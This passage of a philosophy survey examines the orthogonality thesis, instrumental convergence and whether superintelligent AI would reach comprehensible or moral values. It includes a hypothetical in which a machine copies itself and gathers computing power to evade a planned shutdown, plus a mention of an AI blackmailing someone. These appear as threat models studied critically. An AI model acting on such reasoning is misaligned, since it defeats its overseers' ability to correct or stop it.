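Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong claims that all these combinations are equally likely. Bostrom notes that an agent can be logically possible without being easy to build, and Armstrong says that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals. The arguments above support only the modest claim that a highly intelligent AI would not necessarily be benign. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people move from this claim to saying there is a substantial chance that such an AI will be hostile, and sometimes to saying that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated.

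The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle whether an AI's goals will be easy to state. The paperclip maximizer's goal is alien but fully understandable, so it is a counterexample to the idea that superhuman intelligence must come with incomprehensible values. But the thesis also allows goals that no human could grasp, so someone who expects simple goals needs a further reason.

Bostrom says it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal down. But companies now produce large AI models by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its score in training. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that the only preferences this makes disproportionately easy to instil are "complex, weird, and unintended ones". They use making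 titanium cubes as an example of a possible goal, but they expect actual goals to be messier. If they are right, an AI's goals might be as strange as counting sand and much harder to put into a sentence, though not necessarily beyond human concepts.

### Predicting an agent without understanding its goal

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will want. If its designers are competent enough to give it a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it began as a detailed digital copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even if we know almost nothing about its final goal, we can predict some of what it will want by asking what would help with nearly any goal.

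This last method relies on what he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The method works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

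Suppose a machine's final goal depends on a concept no human can acquire. Its operators use "zeb" as a label for whatever it wants. They know that it wants to make as much zeb as it can over the next hundred days, that it makes r units a day, and that it would make twice as much with twice the computing power. They plan to switch it off permanently after ten days.

If the machine does nothing, it will make 10r units. If it could spend the first two days copying itself to a computer elsewhere, with an even chance that the copy would run for the ninety days after the shutdown, it would expect 8r from the original and half of 90r from the copy, or 53r altogether. If it instead spent one day getting a second computer, it would make 2r a day for the remaining nine days, or 18r. Both options beat 10r for any positive r, so the comparison doesn't depend on what zeb is. The operators can predict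 that the machine will seek computing power and try to get around the shutdown, unless something makes those options worse than doing nothing, even though they have no idea what zeb is or why anything would want it.

The prediction depends on the kind of goal. A machine that wanted exactly one unit of zeb by tonight might have no use for the other ninety-nine days. But even a modest goal can lead an agent to keep using resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do and loses nothing by using resources, it has no reason to stop.

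An agent's behaviour also depends on its circumstances. It may gain little from trying to expand if equally powerful rivals already hold the available resources. Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as something with its goal carries on. People may also correctly predict that an agent will seek resources without predicting how, since a superintelligence might use plans they never thought of or physics nobody has discovered. Whether such behaviour would end in catastrophe is a separate question.

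### Where human kindness came from

Kindness is not on Bostrom's list of convergent aims, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that humans acquired it by a route that AI training does not repeat. They say early humans used their own brains as templates for other people's, and could not fully separate the feelings they imagined in others from their own. People still wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that sympathy grew partly out of this overlap. An AI has no pain signals and, at the start of training, no human-like brain. It has to learn about humans as something unlike itself, so it could become very good at predicting their pain without having any reaction like a wince.

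Yudkowsky and Soares also think that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into a general goodwill because these feelings evolved before our ancestors could reason explicitly about whom to help. They imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Evolution might have given these aliens instincts that distinguished a relative who shares 50 percent of their ancestry from one who shares 12.5 percent, but no warmth towards strangers. They think accidents of culture mattered too. On their reading of history, the Christian belief that God made all people helped to end most slavery, and they doubt that humanity would have reached the same moral view whatever path history took. They don't think that raising an AI like a child would solve the problem, because a different kind of mind would respond differently to the same upbringing.

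They compare human values to the blood in a human arm. A robot arm works without blood, though someone who had only seen living arms might expect it to need some.

Yudkowsky and Soares call parts of this story a guess and admit that it is oversimplified. Even if it is accurate, it describes one way for a mind to become kind and doesn't rule out others. Language models are in a very different position from the imagined aliens because they learn from an enormous amount of text written by people who already had human values. Yudkowsky and Soares know this and still think an alien society is much more likely to be kind than an AI trained to predict human text. The evolutionary story alone doesn't show how much difference the text makes.

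### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can go with any goal, for instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. They object that the usual argument for existential risk switches to another meaning of "intelligence" when it claims that a superintelligence would escape human control. That claim is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the argument needs the word to have one meaning throughout. In their view, an AI with general intelligence could ask whether its goal was worth having, just as an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

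To press the objection, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. These writers don't seem to expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it would realise the first two things but not the third.

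Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but doubts that reflection would usually change it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would still judge both goals by the number of paperclips they would produce. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. One exception he gives is a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip in its path unless the machine adopts the new goal, and promises 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine would then switch, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

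Häggström also discusses a question from the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its final goal was never paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. This makes the paperclip maximizer consistent, but only by definition, because any agent that changes its mind on reflection is said never to have had the goal in the first place. The reply doesn't show how many real agents have goals that fixed. People may not have them. Häggström suspects that we are unclear about our own final goals, if we have any, and Petersen's doubts about Scrooge support the same conclusion.

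Häggström says that AlphaGo+++ can consider all the thoughts it supposedly cannot reach, but that intelligence also means rejecting what is false. If the machine uses "better" to mean "wins more games of Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it is false in the machine's sense when both lead to the same number of wins. He recognises that this argument assumes "better" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals, an assumption moral realists reject.

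In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies by distinguishing between understanding morality and caring about it. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and answer any question about what it ought to do, yet have no motive to do it. People do sometimes revise their final goals, but Dung suggests that a machine's final goal might be more like the human need to breathe, which nobody revises.

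### Abilities and goals that develop together

Understanding and caring might be harder to separate in practice. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning about the world and learning to respond to its ethically relevant features may depend on each other. Railton draws on evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, an AI that became superintelligent would probably acquire moral abilities along the way, though an amoral superintelligence would still be possible.

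Dung answers that moral abilities are different from moral goals. Undermining the thesis would require showing that an agent must have particular goals to learn particular abilities, and he thinks current AI research gives some reason to doubt this. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that programmers specify, and they can train it to excel with almost any reward. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collected rewards. Dung leaves open whether the same holds for the wide range of real-world abilities that a superintelligence would need. He also treats the reward as determining the system's goal, in an undemanding sense of "goal" that refers to patterns of behaviour. A system could instead learn an aim that only correlated with the reward during training, and that aim might be much harder to identify than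 a game score.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence needs values from the start. In animals the two evolved together. A bitter taste is both a judgement that a berry is bad and a prediction that eating it will make the animal ill. Heylighen thinks any agent in a complicated world needs values like this to direct its attention, because it can't examine every possibility. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60 (about 4 × 10^88) possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

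He argues that language models avoid the problem because they absorb human values together with human knowledge. A model asked to maximise paperclip production might propose new materials and machines, but he puts the probability that it would suggest feeding people into the factory at zero, since almost nothing in its training would lead it to that idea. He expects an AI with one rigid goal to be overwhelmed by possibilities, unable even to list everything that might interfere with its factory, from hurricanes to nesting birds.

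Heylighen's own chess example shows a gap in this argument. As Müller and Cannon point out, superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero already exist and pursue the single goal of winning. They have learned which moves are worth considering, so they don't search 10^88 sequences. Heylighen can fairly reply that chess is a closed world with clear rules, and that an agent in the open world would need much richer ways to pick out what is relevant. But such an agent could learn what is relevant to paperclips without having to care about people. It would also only have to remove enough obstacles to achieve its goal, not all of them.

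His claim about language models is more convincing because it concerns what is likely, not just what is possible. A system that learned to think from human writing may well acquire something like human preferences. But he also warns that an AI trying to save a user from being fired might look for incriminating evidence and blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent this with guardrails, but the need for guardrails is hard to reconcile with a probability of zero for the worst ideas.

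If Heylighen is right about where these systems get their values, those values would be familiar but very hard to state. He argues that human values are too numerous, too dependent on context and too often unconscious to write down. The paperclip maximizer, by contrast, has a goal that is easy to state but that no human shares. So a value that takes volumes to describe is not necessarily alien, let alone incomprehensible.

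### Goals that lose their meaning

A goal that is easy to state may not stay that way as the agent learns. Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, uses the term "ontological crisis" for the problem of carrying values from one picture of reality to another. He thinks humans get through such crises because their values are loose and varied. A person thinks over a disturbing discovery when rested, when hungry and while imagining what a friend would say, and gradually settles on a new outlook. A mind with one precisely defined goal lacks this flexibility.

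Gillis concludes that a paperclip maximizer would have to choose between its goal and its ability to do pioneering science. If it avoided discoveries that might upset its picture of the world, it would probably never understand humans well enough to defeat them. If it pursued those discoveries, its goal would drift. His argument assumes, but does not prove, that only a loose, human-like mind can survive an ontological crisis. He does not conclude that people would be safe, because the goal might drift towards something "possibly weirdly alien" before the AI became dangerous.

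Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent could also translate its old goal into the terms of its new picture of the world. People often do this easily. Someone who learns that a chair is mostly empty space still wants to sit down, and a machine could probably find paperclips under any theory of physics. Translation is harder when a goal refers to something that turns out not to exist, like the ghosts whose welfare worried some people in Conitzer's discussion. The old goal may not determine which translation is correct, and humans may be unable to learn the new terms. An AI could therefore start with a goal that a child could write down and end with one that no human could state. People would still know the original goal, so they would know more about the AI's values than a cricket knows about why people keep promises.

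## The case that greater intelligence leads to moral truth

An AI's goals might also change because it discovers what is worth wanting. If so, a superintelligence could end up with good values whatever goal it started with.

1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A better reasoner discovers more of them.
3. A rational agent that discovers a moral truth is moved to act on it.
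4. So a superintelligence would act well.

Parfit argued for the first premise, and his optimism about progress in ethics supports the second. Followers of Kant tend to accept the third, as do moral internalists, who think that anyone who judges an act right is at least somewhat moved to do it. Petersen reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the problem of how an AI could acquire a complicated goal at all.

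### Whether intelligence finds moral truth

Parfit thought that some truths about what we have reason to do are as plain as 1 + 1 = 2. One, as Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter?* explains, is that a person has a reason to avoid future agony whether or not she cares about it now. Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Such a man ignores a reason of this kind. If such reasons exist, it is natural to expect a more capable mind to notice more of them, much as a better mathematician proves more theorems.

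Very able people disagree about ethics, which makes it harder to argue that intelligence leads to moral truth. Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham, neither of them ignorant, reached different conclusions about what people ought to do. Parfit thought such disagreements might not last. Allan Gibbard, reviewing Parfit's *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books, reports Parfit's view that Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick were "climbing the same mountain" by different routes. Parfit also considered non-religious ethics the youngest and least advanced of the sciences. If he was right, a superintelligence might quickly do work that would take people generations. But Kant and Sidgwick were both human, so any agreement between them might come from what humans have in common, and a different kind of mind might not share it.

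Dung mentions some historical evidence for the second premise. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence that intelligence improves moral judgement, because many of these people were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues and friends, and so had other reasons to oppose the Nazis. Even if the pattern is real, it comes from people, who nearly all start with some sympathy for others, while a machine might start with none.

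The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that reasoning would lead every mind to the same values. She is a constructivist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that any truths about what we ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. In Street's version, an agent's reasons depend largely on the values it starts with, and people have similar reasons because they share a human nature. In her view, a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torture above all else would have reason to torture. A superintelligence could therefore discover every truth about its own reasons without finding a reason to spare us.

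Street also argues that realists should doubt their own moral beliefs. If moral truth is independent of us, and coherent minds can start from almost any values, humans would have to be as lucky as a lottery winner to have started near the truth, so we should bet that we didn't. The philosopher Richard Chappell objects that we know the tickets in a lottery have equal chances, but have no similar reason to think every set of values is equally likely to be correct. If he is right, people can put some trust in their starting values. But an AI that started from bad values could still reason flawlessly and never reach good ones.

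### Whether the truth would move a machine

Even a superintelligence that knew every moral truth might not care about them, so the argument also needs a reason to think that moral knowledge motivates. Moral internalism would provide one. In the strong form that Dung discusses, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Externalists think a person can judge that she ought to give to charity yet feel no inclination to, because the motive has to come from something else, such as a desire to be good.

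Häggström pointed out in 2018 that strong internalism, moral realism and the claim that people can know moral truths together seem to imply that a superintelligence must be moral. Dung notes that these views are reasonably popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 percent favoured internalism and 45 percent externalism. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27 percent would favour both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the actual share is probably lower.

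Many internalists hold a weaker view. A depressed person may judge that she ought to visit a sick friend and have no desire to go. To allow for this, some internalists say that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or who meet some other condition. A superintelligence might not meet that condition. Other internalists say that stronger motives can outweigh the moral one. If so, a machine with a weak motive to spare people and a strong motive to make paperclips would make paperclips at people's expense.

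Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give good advice but have no motive to follow it herself. A strong internalist can accept that such a professor exists, but will say she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to do what she recommends. Perhaps she uses "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong, or perhaps she lacks the concept. The internalist could describe a superintelligence in the same way if it said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so we can't use it to predict whether a machine will be kind.

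A defender of the convergence argument could reply that only those who are moved by a moral truth can really grasp it. On that view, such a machine has not learned that killing is wrong, so perhaps it is not a superintelligence in the full sense. This reply preserves the argument's conclusion but makes it useless for safety, because a machine that lacked only moral judgement could still outplan everyone. The reply would be reassuring only if failing to grasp moral truths also made the machine worse at other things, as Railton suspects.

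In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider other ways intelligence could lead to good behaviour. An AI might treat people well because this served its existing goals, because it had a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or because it valued human welfare for its own sake. They judge these routes insufficient, or unlikely to arise in a highly intelligent AI without deliberate design. For instance, an AI that cooperates only because it benefits has no reason to continue once it can do better alone.

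### Petersen's argument from unfinished goals

Petersen does without most of these assumptions. He starts from a practical problem that Bostrom also recognises, that programmers cannot write down a complicated goal. Programming languages have no basic term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, and then define the terms in the definition, until everything was expressed as mathematical operations and locations in memory. Paperclips are difficult to define too. Someone could scan a paperclip and tell the machine to make more things like it, but that would leave open whether the paperclip's history mattered, or the specks of dust on its surface. If nobody can specify the goal in advance, the machine has to learn it.

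It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. If a machine changes its goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed to meet some standard, and that standard looks like the machine's real final goal. If it changes its goal for no reason, it has learned nothing. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma".

His solution is coherence, a standard substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres is incoherent, so the machine has to revise it. The same is true of a goal to make paperclips from a material it believes does not exist. Goals can also guide beliefs, since a machine whose goal is to make stronger and lighter paperclips has a reason to study materials.

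Bostrom's favoured method for teaching an AI human values, based on work by Daniel Dewey, uses this kind of reasoning. The AI considers many utility functions that might be the right one and averages them to find the value of a possible world w:

V(w) = Σ P(U is right | w) × U(w)

U(w) is the value that one candidate function assigns to the world w, and P is the AI's confidence that this function is the right one if w is the actual world. The sum runs over all the candidates. As the AI learns more, its confidence in each candidate changes, and so does its working goal. This is far from a usable design because nobody knows how to specify what makes a function "right" or how the AI should update its confidence, and the calculation would be much too large to carry out.

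Coherence alone may not make an agent good. Kant thought that having a consistent policy for acting commits any agent to ethics, and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended a similar view. Gibbard objected that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. Petersen considers the Kantian view too controversial to rely on, so he adds to coherence beliefs he thinks any superintelligence would have about itself.

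An agent that makes plans has to rely on its future self to carry them out. But it can be unclear what counts as a program's future self, because a program can copy itself, exchange memories with another program or rewrite its own design. Bostrom suggests that it might sometimes make more sense to distinguish such agents by their goals, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies or memories. It would then make no important difference to a machine whether it finished a job itself or a descendant did.

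Petersen extends the argument to the machine's predecessors, who aimed it at their goals just as it aims its successors at its own. These predecessors include its human designers, so the machine can learn what its unfinished goal is by asking what they wanted. They presumably wanted paperclips to hold paper. The machine would therefore make useful paperclips, which requires leaving some paper and some people to use it.

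Even if the designer were a mad scientist who wanted to turn everyone into paperclips to take revenge on a former boss, her goals would be connected to other people's in the same way. Petersen thinks the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and theirs, so it would have to take everyone's goals into account and reconcile them as far as it could. He argues that reasoning coherently about all creatures' goals in order to form one's own plausibly counts as ethical reasoning.

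The inference from blurred boundaries to shared goals is questionable. A machine could accept that no sharp line separates its goals from people's and still give most of those people no weight. Knowing why someone made you also doesn't commit you to their purpose. A child whose parents wanted an heir for the farm may understand their plan and still become a dentist. Petersen could answer that the child has other goals, whereas the machine's goal is unfinished and the machine needs some way to complete it. That seems fair if training leaves the goal open, but training might settle it in a way nobody intended.

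Even a machine that took its designers' intentions seriously could go wrong if it used the averaging formula. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that only useful paperclips count and 1 percent sure that any paperclip counts. It can make a billion useful paperclips and leave people alive, or kill everyone and make a trillion useless ones. If each paperclip that counts is worth one unit, the first option is worth a billion units on either reading. The second is worth nothing on the likely reading and a trillion units on the unlikely one. Its average is ten billion, so the machine would choose it. Designers could limit how much any one reading can add to the total, but a machine could be coherent without such a limit.

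Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, partly because his argument needs several claims to all be true. Six independent claims, each 82 percent likely, would have about a 30 percent chance of all being true. His argument also doesn't cover goals that people can fully specify, such as making as many paperclips as possible of an exact alloy, shape and size. He is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a simple goal, but admits that if it could, "we would still be in serious trouble".

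### Coherent people with strange preferences

Petersen argues that an agent's goals must fit together over time, using a version of Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays from Street's 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Street's character Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will try to cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot. To Petersen, Hortense seems to change her final goals twice a week. By Bostrom's own account, that would make her instrumentally irrational, because agents generally have reason to keep their final goals.

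Street also describes someone who has no such conflict, Indy, whose psychology changes every Tuesday because of some bizarre evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he still feels pain but is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk, and he doesn't mind Tuesday pain before or after it happens either. Street argues that Indy is not obviously irrational. Petersen agrees that he is coherent, because Indy always avoids the distress that pain normally causes, and on Tuesdays pain doesn't cause him any.

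Indy's preference looks pointless until we learn how his mind works and see that nearly everyone shares it. Someone who saw only his hospital appointments might find his values incomprehensible. Some of an AI's strange choices could have similar explanations.

Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objects that Indy is not the kind of man Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no other way to tell the day, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His preference may therefore depend on this change in his experience rather than on the date. Chappell instead imagines a man whose mind works the same way all week and who cares about Tuesdays as such.

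He then offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. A machine will produce the suffering and, if necessary, make Indy believe that Tuesday is Wednesday so that he cannot become detached from the pain. If Indy is truly indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays, he will choose Tuesday, but then he no longer seems reasonable.

Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever. This supports Parfit's claim that a final goal can be irrational, but it is a problem for Petersen. Chappell's man never changes his preferences or plots against himself, so a demand for coherence gives him no obvious reason to give up his indifference. If he is making a mistake, checking his goals for conflicts would not reveal it. A superintelligence might have a mistaken goal of the same kind.

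### Agreement that leaves people out

In *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015), the philosopher Tim Mulgan argues that a machine can be extremely good at achieving its goals without being a rational agent in any rich sense, but that a machine we could rely on to look after people would have to be one. It would need to understand what it is like to have goals that someone can thwart, or relationships that can go badly. He adds that if Kantians are right, the values of rational agents eventually converge, so a machine designed to be friendly might not keep the values its designers gave it.

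Mulgan suggests that every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with almost any goal, and that a superintelligence would not be satisfied with what humans know. It might discover a God, a purpose behind the universe or some other source of value, and reprogram itself to serve that instead. Mulgan calls it anthropocentric to assume that this higher purpose would include caring for humans. The God might have no interest in us, and machines designed to be friendly might reluctantly set us aside. Trying to build a friendly AI could then leave people worse off.

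Mulgan gives no evidence that there is such a purpose to find. A reader who commented on his post objects that Kant's moral principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. Still, anyone who relies on moral truth to keep people safe has to explain why it would favour us. Even moral theories in which human welfare matters don't always put humans first. If morality requires producing as much happiness as possible, for example, it might require an AI to give our resources to other beings that would enjoy them more. People could understand this reasoning and still have good reason to fear it.

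Humans might also be unable to follow the machine's reasoning. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, expects humans and autonomous machines to develop different moral outlooks because they change their minds in different ways. She thinks most human values rest on habits, which are patterns of thought or behaviour so familiar that it takes effort to notice them. Breaking a habit, such as smoking, can be painful. Meeting someone very different can surprise people into questioning their habits and the moral views based on them.

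Machines can also revise their models when a prediction fails, and engineers can stop them from becoming too certain to learn. But Delacroix doubts that they can have habits in the human sense, or be surprised as people are. She therefore expects their moral views to grow further from ours until we probably could not understand them. Slowing their development would not solve the problem, because their views would be changing in a different direction from ours as well as faster.

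Different ways of learning can lead to the same answer. A child counting on her fingers and a calculator both get twelve when they add seven and five. If there are moral truths and both people and machines can find them, the two might reach them by different routes, as Parfit thought Kant and Sidgwick were doing. Delacroix's prediction is more plausible if there are no such truths, or if morality depends on bodily feelings and habits that machines lack.

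If a machine reached a moral truth beyond our concepts, we might be unable to tell it from a mistake. Suppose a superintelligence forbids anyone to build in an ordinary-looking valley and says the reason involves something we cannot understand. It could say this whether its morality was correct or mistaken. A simple program can check each step of a mathematical proof too long for anyone to follow, but there is no comparable program for ethics.

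People could test the machine on moral questions whose answers they feel sure of, and they would have good reason to distrust it if it recommended torture for fun. But a machine could give all the expected answers and still be wrong about the valley, and an unexpected answer might mean that it had noticed a mistake of ours. If a cricket could judge human conduct, it would probably think that a woman who walked miles to keep a promise was wasting her energy. Conitzer is right that moral realism affects how far we could trust a superintelligence to work out what is right. If moral realism is true, there are correct answers for the machine to find, but that would not give us a way to check whether it had found them.

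### The hope for better values than ours

In *Living with artificial intelligence*, Price and Vold say that for safety's sake we want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, since people often fall short morally. They also ask whether AI would eventually have to police human values, and how much autonomy people would lose. A machine that was simply more honest or fair than we are would not be very mysterious, because we could understand its criticisms even when we resented them.

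A more ambitious hope is that AI will develop worthwhile values that humans cannot understand. Nate Soares would consider it a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had fun in ways he struggled to understand, but he does not expect this to happen by default. People have selfish desires, such as wanting vanilla ice cream, and more inclusive ones, such as wanting everyone to have ice cream they enjoy and wanting aliens to get whatever aliens enjoy. Soares thinks the inclusive desires are still human desires, and that an AI will not have them unless people find a way to give them to it.

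He illustrates this with a story in which people from Earth meet the drones of an Ant Queen. The drones say they would like to kill the humans and take their resources, but will trade with them because the humans are too powerful. When the humans ask whether all sentient beings naturally respect one another, the drones say no, that is just something humans do. In another story, an AI destroys all life on Earth and uses the resources of other galaxies to stage complex puppet shows in which no two utterances are alike. The shows have no audience, and even the AI can't enjoy them because it has never had any feelings.

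Soares says he is mainly stating his position, and the stories don't prove it. A moral realist could reply that concern for other minds is correct whether or not the Ant Queen has it. But even realists need a reason to think an AI's strange values would be correct. The puppet shows might be as hard for us to understand as alien fun would be, so strangeness alone isn't evidence that a value is better than ours. Soares cares whether there is anyone in that future to enjoy it. People could agree with him without knowing what the enjoyment was like, although they would need some way to tell whether such unfamiliar minds felt anything.

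## The case that a value must be intelligible to be a value

The arguments so far leave open the possibility of a machine whose values no human could ever understand. Some philosophers would say that no such machine could exist. When we say that someone values something, we explain her actions by what she wants and why it appeals to her. If nobody could ever explain a creature's behaviour this way, we would have no more reason to say it has values than to say that a river values the sea.

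### What can count as a value

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what he wants it for, he says he just wants it. Anscombe thinks a listener who took him seriously would then ask what was desirable about the mud. He might answer that it symbolizes something, that he finds it delightful, or that he likes having something of his own, and any of these answers would help the listener understand him. If he sees nothing good about the mud, it is no longer clear what he means by "want".

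*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes two requirements from Anscombe's book. A man has to see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and the good he has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good". He can still be wrong about whether what he wants will bring that good. If he wants mud because he believes it will cure his rash, we understand him even if it won't, because health really is a form of good.

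Terrible values can meet these requirements. Anscombe discusses Satan's resolution in *Paradise Lost* to make evil his good, and says that one can still ask him what the good of evil is. He might answer that goodness is slavish and that he keeps his will free by rejecting it. People recognise freedom as a good, so they can understand what Satan wants even if it horrifies them. A machine could also meet Anscombe's demand by appealing to a good that people recognise, and still be their enemy.

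Bostrom's sand-counter seems to fail the test, since it can't say what is good about counting sand. But Anscombe also thinks that the most basic sign of wanting something is trying to get it, and the sand-counter tries very hard. People normally see some good in what they try to get, but a machine might not. We could then either say that the machine wants to count sand or keep the word "want" for creatures that see some good in what they pursue, but the machine would behave the same way in either case.

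Philippa Foot made a similar argument about morality in "Moral Beliefs", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) dates to 1959. She was arguing against philosophers who thought that a person's attitude makes a judgement moral, whatever the judgement is about. Suppose someone believes he has a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour, and praises others for doing it. Foot asks why we should call this a moral view and not some sort of game. She thinks nobody could regard the clasping as morally good without connecting it to human good or harm.

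She compares this with pride. A man who believes he has won the prize for the best pumpkin can be proud of it, but he can't intelligibly stay proud after learning that someone else's pumpkin won. Nor can he intelligibly be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, unless some special background, such as recovery from a stroke, makes the movement an achievement.

An observer who didn't know about the stroke might conclude that the man's pride made no sense, just as Indy's indifference to Tuesday pain looks pointless until we learn how his mind works. People who saw no point in an AI's behaviour would need some reason to think they weren't missing similar background information.

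Foot's condition mentions human good, which looks too narrow for machines. If a group of AIs thought it wrong to erase one another's memories, people could see what harm the rule was meant to prevent, even if no human benefited from it. So it seems natural to widen the condition to any good or harm we can recognise. But someone who believes in incomprehensible values thinks there may be goods we can't recognise. Foot's examples don't rule that out, though they do show that we would have no grounds for calling an AI's practice moral if we couldn't recognise any good it served or harm it prevented.

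Foot later gave up the idea that everyone has reason to be moral, though she still thought that facts about human life limit what morality can be about. In a 1972 paper she wrote that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". So even if she is right about what counts as a moral view, an AI might not hold one.

### Davidson's argument from charity

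Anscombe and Foot consider single desires or practices, while Donald Davidson's "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) is about whole minds. It argues against the idea that there could be speakers whose language and concepts we could not translate into our own at all.

Davidson starts from the claim that what someone says depends on both what she believes and what her words mean, and that an interpreter can't observe either separately. In his example, a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls are sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. Your friend may have mistaken one for the other, or he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, a difference in how he uses the word is more plausible than a mistake.

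This conclusion relies on the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take a speaker to be largely right and reasonable by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson argues that interpretation is impossible without charity, because if we allowed that a speaker might be wrong about nearly everything, her words could mean anything.

Davidson's essay is mainly about belief and meaning, but its reasoning extends to values. If a woman walks out into the rain without an umbrella, she may want to get wet or may not know it is raining. We can settle on one explanation only by assuming that most of her beliefs and wants make sense.

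1. We have reason to credit an AI with values only if we can interpret some of what it says or does.
2. We can interpret it only by taking it to be largely right and reasonable by our own lights.
3. So we never have reason to credit an AI with values that are wholly incomprehensible to us.

Davidson's argument rules out crediting a mind with values when we can understand nothing in it, but it allows for a mind that we mostly understand and that has some values we can't grasp. Interpreters often run into local failures like this, and they notice them because the rest makes sense. The cricket argument concludes only that *some* of an AI's values would be beyond us, so Davidson's argument doesn't refute it.

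The conclusion is also about what we could have reason to believe. Davidson thought this made little difference, because a fully informed interpreter could find out everything there is to know about what a speaker believes and means. But if minds exist whether or not anyone can interpret them, a wholly incomprehensible AI might have values that we would never have grounds to ascribe to it.

A defender of incomprehensible values could respond to the argument by proposing a chain of translators. Davidson considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. With AI, people might understand one system, which understands a more capable system, and so on up to a system whose values no person could grasp. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian might tell us so,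 but then we would have to wonder whether we had translated that claim correctly.

With AI, we could at least look for evidence. If the intermediate system described what its successor was trying to do, and its predictions about the successor's behaviour came true a thousand times, we would have some reason to think it understood something that we didn't. But its accurate predictions might come from a statistical model of the successor, without any grasp of the successor's values.

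### Nagel's nine-year-olds

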